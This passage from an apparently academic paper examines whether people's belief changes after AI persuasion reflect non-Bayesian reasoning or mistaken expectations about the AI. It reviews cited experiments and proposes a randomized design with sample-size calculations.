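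Ignoring a clear request from an acquaintance can be a sensible response to an unlikely message, even though it looks like a failure to update. The established non-Bayesian rules that Noor and Yang review do not produce this difference between rare and common signals, so the difference could help distinguish distrust from poor reasoning. Distrust seems common even in the laboratory. In an experiment by Hu (2026), which Noor and Yang cite, 95 percent of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in the source of their information.

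The idea that people misjudge AI can also be tested. If it is right, people should become harder to mislead as they gain experience, as the quiz takers did with Claude, and the AI should persuade them less once they learn that it may be biased. Both results could have turned out otherwise, but neither rules out non-Bayesian updating, since people who reason badly can also learn and take warnings into account.

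The table below compares the three explanations with the main findings. "Informative dialogue" means that people receive real evidence and have correct expectations about the AI. Several findings rule this out as the full explanation. Only a belief that moved away from 100 could rule out mistaken expectations while leaving non-Bayesian updating possible, and only if 100 meant the person was certain.

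| Finding | Non-Bayesian updating | Mistaken prior or expectations | Informative dialogue | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in false theories falls after debunking | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| The fall lasts two months | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| AI that makes more claims persuades more | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Debunking fails without counterevidence | Fits unless fluency alone persuades | Fits | Fits | Only from some non-Bayesian accounts |
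| A warning about bias reduces the shift | Fits if people heed the source | Fits | Fits | Only from some non-Bayesian accounts |
| Belief in false theories rises after bunking | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Yes, against informative dialogue |
| People cannot tell inaccurate claims from accurate ones | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly | Partly, against informative dialogue |
| Quiz takers learn to resist wrong answers | Possible, but not predicted | Fits | Does not fit | Partly, in favor of mistaken expectations |
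| Some people leave a rating of 100 | Fits | Fits only if 100 is rounded | Fits only if 100 is rounded | Only if 100 means certainty |

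## Which experiment would tell the explanations apart?

Researchers have to measure participants' expectations as well as their beliefs to tell whether people update badly or only misjudge the AI. Under Molavi's theorem, almost any ratings fit Bayes' rule, but the theorem no longer applies if researchers can learn a person's full expectations about the evidence and limit what other information reaches her. Both are difficult in a free conversation, but some additional measurements would help.

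### Asking people what they expect to believe

The most direct test of Bayes plausibility is to ask someone, before she talks to the AI, what she expects to believe afterwards. If her expected belief differs from her current one, she violates the condition, regardless of whether the theory is true or how the AI behaves.

The answer depends on how the question is worded. The believer from the earlier examples has a 58 percent chance of ending at 0.966 and a 42 percent chance of ending at 0.571. If a researcher asks where she will most likely end up, she should answer 97 percent, although her average is 80 percent. It would be better to ask her to divide 100 chances among ranges of belief. She would put 42 in the range from 50 to 60 percent and 58 in the range from 90 to 100 percent. Using the middle of each range gives an average of 78 percent, so the ranges introduce only a small error.

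Many people will probably say they expect no change, which passes the test but may show only that they haven't thought about it. Asking them to divide 100 chances among the beliefs they might hold afterward helps here too. Someone who puts all 100 on her present belief is claiming that nothing the AI could say would change her mind, and any later change in her belief would contradict that claim.

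Asking participants to predict their final rating may also change that rating, because a person who has just predicted that she will stay at 80 may feel bound to do so. Researchers could test this by asking only a random half of the participants for a prediction and comparing the final ratings of the two halves.

Someone who will overreact to the AI's arguments may not know it, so even her honest forecast can average to her prior when she updates poorly.

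### Asking about likelihoods

Researchers could also ask the believer how likely the AI would be to make a case this strong if the theory were true, and how likely if it were false. She would answer 30 and 90 percent, which implies a Bayes factor of 1/3 and a posterior of 0.571. If she reports 0.57, she has updated correctly given her answers, and researchers can check those answers against how often the AI actually makes such a case. If she reports 0.40, she has updated as if the Bayes factor were 1/6, which is more than her answers justify.

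The best single question for separating bad updating from mistaken expectations would be how likely people think the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false, but they may not be able to answer it accurately. Small likelihoods are a particular problem, because saying 2 percent instead of 1 percent can double the Bayes factor. People may also confuse the probability of the evidence given the claim with the probability of the claim given the evidence.

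An experiment by Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, gives some idea of how hard such questions are. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the signals.) They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21, before and after an AI recommended an answer. They told about half of the participants that the AI correctly classified 83 percent of people over 21 and 70 percent of people under 21. At these rates, and with equal numbers of photographs from each age group, the AI's "over" answers were right 73 percent of the time and its "under" answers 80 percent.

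In a survey at the end, the informed participants put these last two figures at 71 and 62 percent on average, which is the wrong way round. They may have been remembering the 83 and 70 instead. But participants who had received no figures made the same mistake, with averages of 65 and 58, so confusion between the two kinds of probability can't be the whole reason.

It is also hard to decide when to ask a participant for her likelihoods. After the conversation, she may choose ones that justify her new belief, but before it, she doesn't know what "a case this strong" refers to. Researchers could first show her sample conversations about other claims, ranked from weak to strong, and ask how often she would expect each level if her theory were true and if it were false. After her own conversation, she would only have to pick the level it matched.

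### Telling people the odds

Researchers can try to correct participants' expectations instead of measuring them. They could tell participants that a coin flip decided which side the AI would argue. If people change their beliefs because they mistake an advocate for an impartial expert, those told about the coin flip should change their beliefs less.

People may not use the information they are given, however. Kovach and colleagues found that informed and uninformed participants updated in much the same way. But the two groups also had almost the same opinion of the AI's overall accuracy, 68 and 67 percent, when the correct figure was 76. Since the information hardly changed what participants expected of the AI, it had little chance to change how they updated. An experiment that discloses a coin flip should therefore ask participants afterwards what they thought the odds were.

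The same data show why an accuracy rate may not determine the correct update. When participants had given a 10 percent chance or less that a person was over 21 and the AI said "over", their average estimate rose from 2.5 to 31.8 percent. The disclosed rates imply a Bayes factor of 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8, which would take someone from 10 percent to 24 percent. The participants did not necessarily overreact, because the disclosed rates cover all the photographs, and a participant needs the rates for photographs that look to her like the one she is judging. If she thinks the AI is especially reliable on faces that fool people, a larger update is reasonable. If researchers don't know what she thinks these rates are, they face the problem in Molavi's theorem again.

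### Matching true and false claims

A Bayesian with accurate likelihoods should become more confident in true claims on average and less confident in false ones. If researchers test both kinds, they can also remove the effect of an overconfident prior. Write $A_T$ for the average final belief in true claims and $A_F$ for the average in false claims, among people who all start at $p$. If they are Bayesian and have accurate likelihoods,

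$$p\,A_T+(1-p)\,A_F=p.$$

The weights come from the participants' own prior, not from the share of claims that are true, so the equation holds even if they started out much too confident. For the believer at 0.80, the left side is 0.80, as before. If she gave her prior and the evidence about half their proper weight, as Agranov and Detkova's participants did, it would be 0.72. If she were Bayesian but had underestimated the AI, which in fact made a strong rebuttal 80 percent of the time whether or not the claim was true, it would be 0.65. If the equation fails, then, the prior can't be the only explanation, but the failure doesn't distinguish bad updating from mistaken expectations about the AI.

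Suitable claims are hard to find. True conspiracy theories such as MK Ultra are usually well documented, and participants may recognize them. Two claims can also have the same average rating even if people have only a vague hunch about one and half remember a documentary about the other, and the half-remembered one may be harder to argue against. Researchers would need obscure claims, and would have to test them on other people first. But they shouldn't try to make the AI's arguments equally good for true and false claims, because any difference in quality is the evidence that participants are supposed to use.

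### Experiments in which the correct update is known

An experiment can be designed so that a Bayesian should not update at all. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked 987 Americans factual questions on subjects such as the murder rate under President Obama. Participants gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants rated the chance that it came from True News.

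If a participant's guess is really her median, she thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below it. She therefore thinks True News has a one-half chance of sending "greater", and so does Fake News, which sends "greater" only when the answer is lower. The Bayes factor is 1, so she learns nothing about the source from the message. Her guess fixes both likelihoods, so Thaler did not have to ask for them.

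Participants nevertheless rated messages that favored their own party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that favored the other party. The difference appeared on eight of the nine political topics, and a replication a year later confirmed it. Thaler told a third of the participants that the two sources were equally likely, which did not significantly change the result.

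Participants might have rated news that favored their party as true just to show their support. But those who gave a second guess were also more likely to follow a message that favored their party, even though they could already have expressed their loyalty in the first guess. A Bayesian explanation remains possible if people's first guesses were biased against their own party and they corrected this on reflection, but Thaler found no sign that they spent longer thinking about favorable messages.

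This is much better evidence of non-Bayesian updating than any before-and-after rating from an AI conversation. But the error it shows is motivated reasoning, a bias toward what people would like to believe. That bias should make believers resist debunking, so it can't explain why their confidence falls.

Thaler also asked some participants how much they would pay for a message. They would pay something, but no more for political messages than for neutral ones. He takes this to mean that they knew they would treat the messages as informative and did not expect to distort them. If so, people's forecasts of their own beliefs could easily miss this bias.

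Barron's *Belief updating* ran a laboratory test using informative signals with known likelihoods. One computerized urn held five blue balls and three red ones, and another held five red and three blue. Participants knew the chance that the computer had picked the mostly blue urn, which was 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 or 5/6 depending on the round. They then saw five draws with replacement and reported a probability after each one. A blue ball has a Bayes factor of 5/3, so someone who starts at 0.50 should move to 0.625 after seeing one.

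Average updating was close to Bayes' rule, and participants responded no more to draws that meant a larger payment than to draws that meant a smaller one. But individuals differed a great deal, and an average can hide this. Suppose half of a group raises the Bayes factor to the power 1.5 and the other half to the power 0.5. After one blue ball they report 0.683 and 0.563. Neither is the correct answer, 0.625, but their average, 0.623, is very close to it.

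Barron also measured how participants used the response scale. In a separate stage, they reported probabilities for events whose odds they knew, which let him infer a person's beliefs from her reports. Studies of AI persuasion could do the same to find out what people mean by 90. The method would help less with an answer of 100 if someone gives it for every probability above 0.85.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use of AI. They had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists saw every patient under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.

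The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped radiologists when the AI was very confident and hurt their accuracy when it was uncertain. A Bayesian with correct beliefs about the AI should never do worse on average with more information. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. Suppose a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds that the patient is ill from even to 3 to 1, and the AI reports the same odds because of the same shadow. The correct odds are still 3 to 1, but a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence will arrive at 9 to 1.

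The benchmark in this study is an estimate. Definitive tests often don't exist, so a condition counted as present if five experienced chest radiologists gave it an average probability above 0.5. Knowing the correct update also doesn't explain why people depart from it. The radiologists being tested had seen 50 sample cases with the AI's output, but Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether they updated badly or applied Bayes' rule to a wrong idea of the AI.

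Experiments with simple signals also remove much of what might make an AI conversation persuasive, including fluent arguments, answers to objections and the awkwardness of disagreeing. Someone who updates correctly on draws of colored balls may still be swayed by confident prose. Researchers could keep the free conversation but first train participants as the radiologists were trained, by showing them a few dozen past conversations and revealing which claims were true. Participants would then have some basis for judging how often the AI can argue well for something false.

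### Models of belief during a conversation

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) models how beliefs change from one message to the next, using 255 conversations between people and AI persuaders. In the standard version of the experiment, participants discussed a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5 for four turns and rated their agreement after each of its messages. Among the participants whom the researchers grouped by rating pattern, about half barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partway back.

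Regression to the mean may explain some of this drift. The AI argued for the claim if a participant had first rated it 50 or lower and against it otherwise. Because the AI's side was not random, the researchers could not compare similar people who heard opposite sides.

Moore and colleagues then built simulated listeners around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change in one alters the others. For example, a listener who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to believe that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each message into separate arguments, identifies the beliefs each one bears on and scores how strongly it supports the persuader's side. The program adjusts the network's probabilities accordingly, and a language model writes the listener's reply.

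Another language model rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked. The simulated listeners scored 81 out of 100, real people scored 80, and a language model without the network scored 65. This is encouraging for anyone who needs realistic simulated listeners, but a listener can look human to a language model without updating its beliefs as humans do. It is more relevant to compare the simulations with how particular people's beliefs changed. To do this, the researchers asked 76 participants about related beliefs as well as the main claim.

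Even a perfect match would not identify the updating rule. Suppose that a listener multiplies her prior odds by $L^c$, where $L$ is the Bayes factor she should apply and $c$ is how strongly she reacts. Then

$$\log(\text{posterior odds})-\log(\text{prior odds})=c\log L,$$

and her ratings reveal only the product on the right. If she falls from 0.80 to 0.571, she may have applied a Bayes factor of 1/3 correctly, with $c=1$. She may also have overreacted to a factor of 0.58, with $c=2$, or underreacted to a factor of 1/9, with $c=0.5$. The network takes the strength of each argument from a language model's score, which need not match the listener's own likelihoods.

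Kovach and colleagues say the rules they fit to their data are descriptions, not proof of a psychological process. Across all participants, two non-Bayesian rules captured about 91 percent of the predictable variation in updating, compared with 42 percent for a flexible version of Bayes' rule. But when they fitted these three rules to each person separately, the Bayesian version fit best for 38 percent of people, more than either of the others.

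### A design that combines the measurements

A better experiment would randomize whether each participant sees a true or false claim, whether the AI argues for or against it, and whether the participant is told that a coin flip chose the AI's side. This makes eight groups. Suppose half of the claims are true and participants initially give each claim a 0.50 probability of being true. Suppose also that the AI makes a strong case with probability 0.9 when it argues for the right side and 0.6 when it argues for the wrong side.

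A listener with correct expectations gives a strong case a Bayes factor of 1.5 in favor of the AI's side and a weak case a factor of 1/4. A listener with mistaken expectations also thinks that the AI chose its own side and chooses correctly two-thirds of the time, which is roughly what the quiz takers seemed to assume about Claude. Until she hears about the coin, she therefore multiplies each factor by 2 in favor of whichever side the AI takes. A non-Bayesian listener gives any fluent argument the same extra factor of 2, whether or not she knows about the coin.

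| Average final belief, from 50% | Informative dialogue, odds hidden or disclosed | Mistaken expectations, odds hidden | Mistaken expectations, odds disclosed | Non-Bayesian, odds hidden or disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, AI argues for | 56% | 71% | 56% | 71% |
| False claim, AI argues for | 44% | 58% | 44% | 58% |
| True claim, AI argues against | 56% | 42% | 56% | 42% |
| False claim, AI argues against | 44% | 29% | 44% | 29% |

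If people learn only from informative dialogue, their beliefs depend on whether the claim is true, not on which side the AI takes. The existing two-sided experiments could not distinguish mistaken expectations from non-Bayesian updating, because the two give identical results when participants don't know the odds used to choose the AI's side. Telling participants these odds should close the 29-point gap between the AI's two sides if mistaken beliefs about how the side was chosen cause the gap, but not if the AI's fluency causes it.

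A gap that survives disclosure could still come from Bayesian updating, because people may also misjudge how well the AI can argue for something false. Suppose a listener knows about the coin but thinks the AI makes a strong case for the wrong side only 30 percent of the time. A strong argument for the claim then raises her belief to 75 percent, and the gap between sides is still 19 points. The non-Bayesian listener also goes to 75 percent after a strong argument. The question about likelihoods can distinguish the two listeners, because the Bayesian would answer 90 and 30 percent, which justifies a belief of 75 percent, while the non-Bayesian would answer 90 and 60, which justifies only 60.

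Participants should also start with about 25 or 75 percent confidence in some claims. At 50 percent the prior odds are 1, and raising 1 to any power leaves it unchanged, so the experiment couldn't distinguish people who neglect their priors from people who don't.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose that researchers want to detect a difference of 3 points between two groups, and that final ratings have a standard deviation of 25. They want an 80 percent chance of finding the difference if it exists (the power of the test) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of people needed in each group is

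$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 25^2}{3^2}\approx 1{,}090,$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5 percent level and 80 percent power. Adjusting for people's first ratings would reduce this. If first and final ratings had a correlation of 0.7, about 560 per group would be enough.

The most important result is whether disclosure changes the gap between the AI's two sides. This is an interaction, a difference between two differences, so its estimate has the random error of four averages instead of two. Detecting a 3-point change in the gap would take about 2,180 people in each of four groups, or 8,720 in total. Dividing each group equally between true and false claims would give eight groups of 1,090.

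Detecting a large effect would take far fewer people. If disclosure reduced the gap by a quarter, about as much as the stronger warning about political bias reduced persuasion, a 26-point gap like the one in the first bunking experiment would shrink by 6.5 points. An experiment with about 1,860 people could detect that change. But showing that disclosure makes almost no difference, as the fluency explanation predicts, requires a precise estimate. With 8,720 people, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about two points either way.

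Comparing true with false claims also requires many claims. If average final belief varied across claims with a standard deviation of 8 points for reasons unrelated to truth, detecting a 3-point difference between true and false claims would take about 112 of each, even with unlimited participants. Comparing the AI's arguments for and against a claim is easier, because the AI can argue both sides of every claim.
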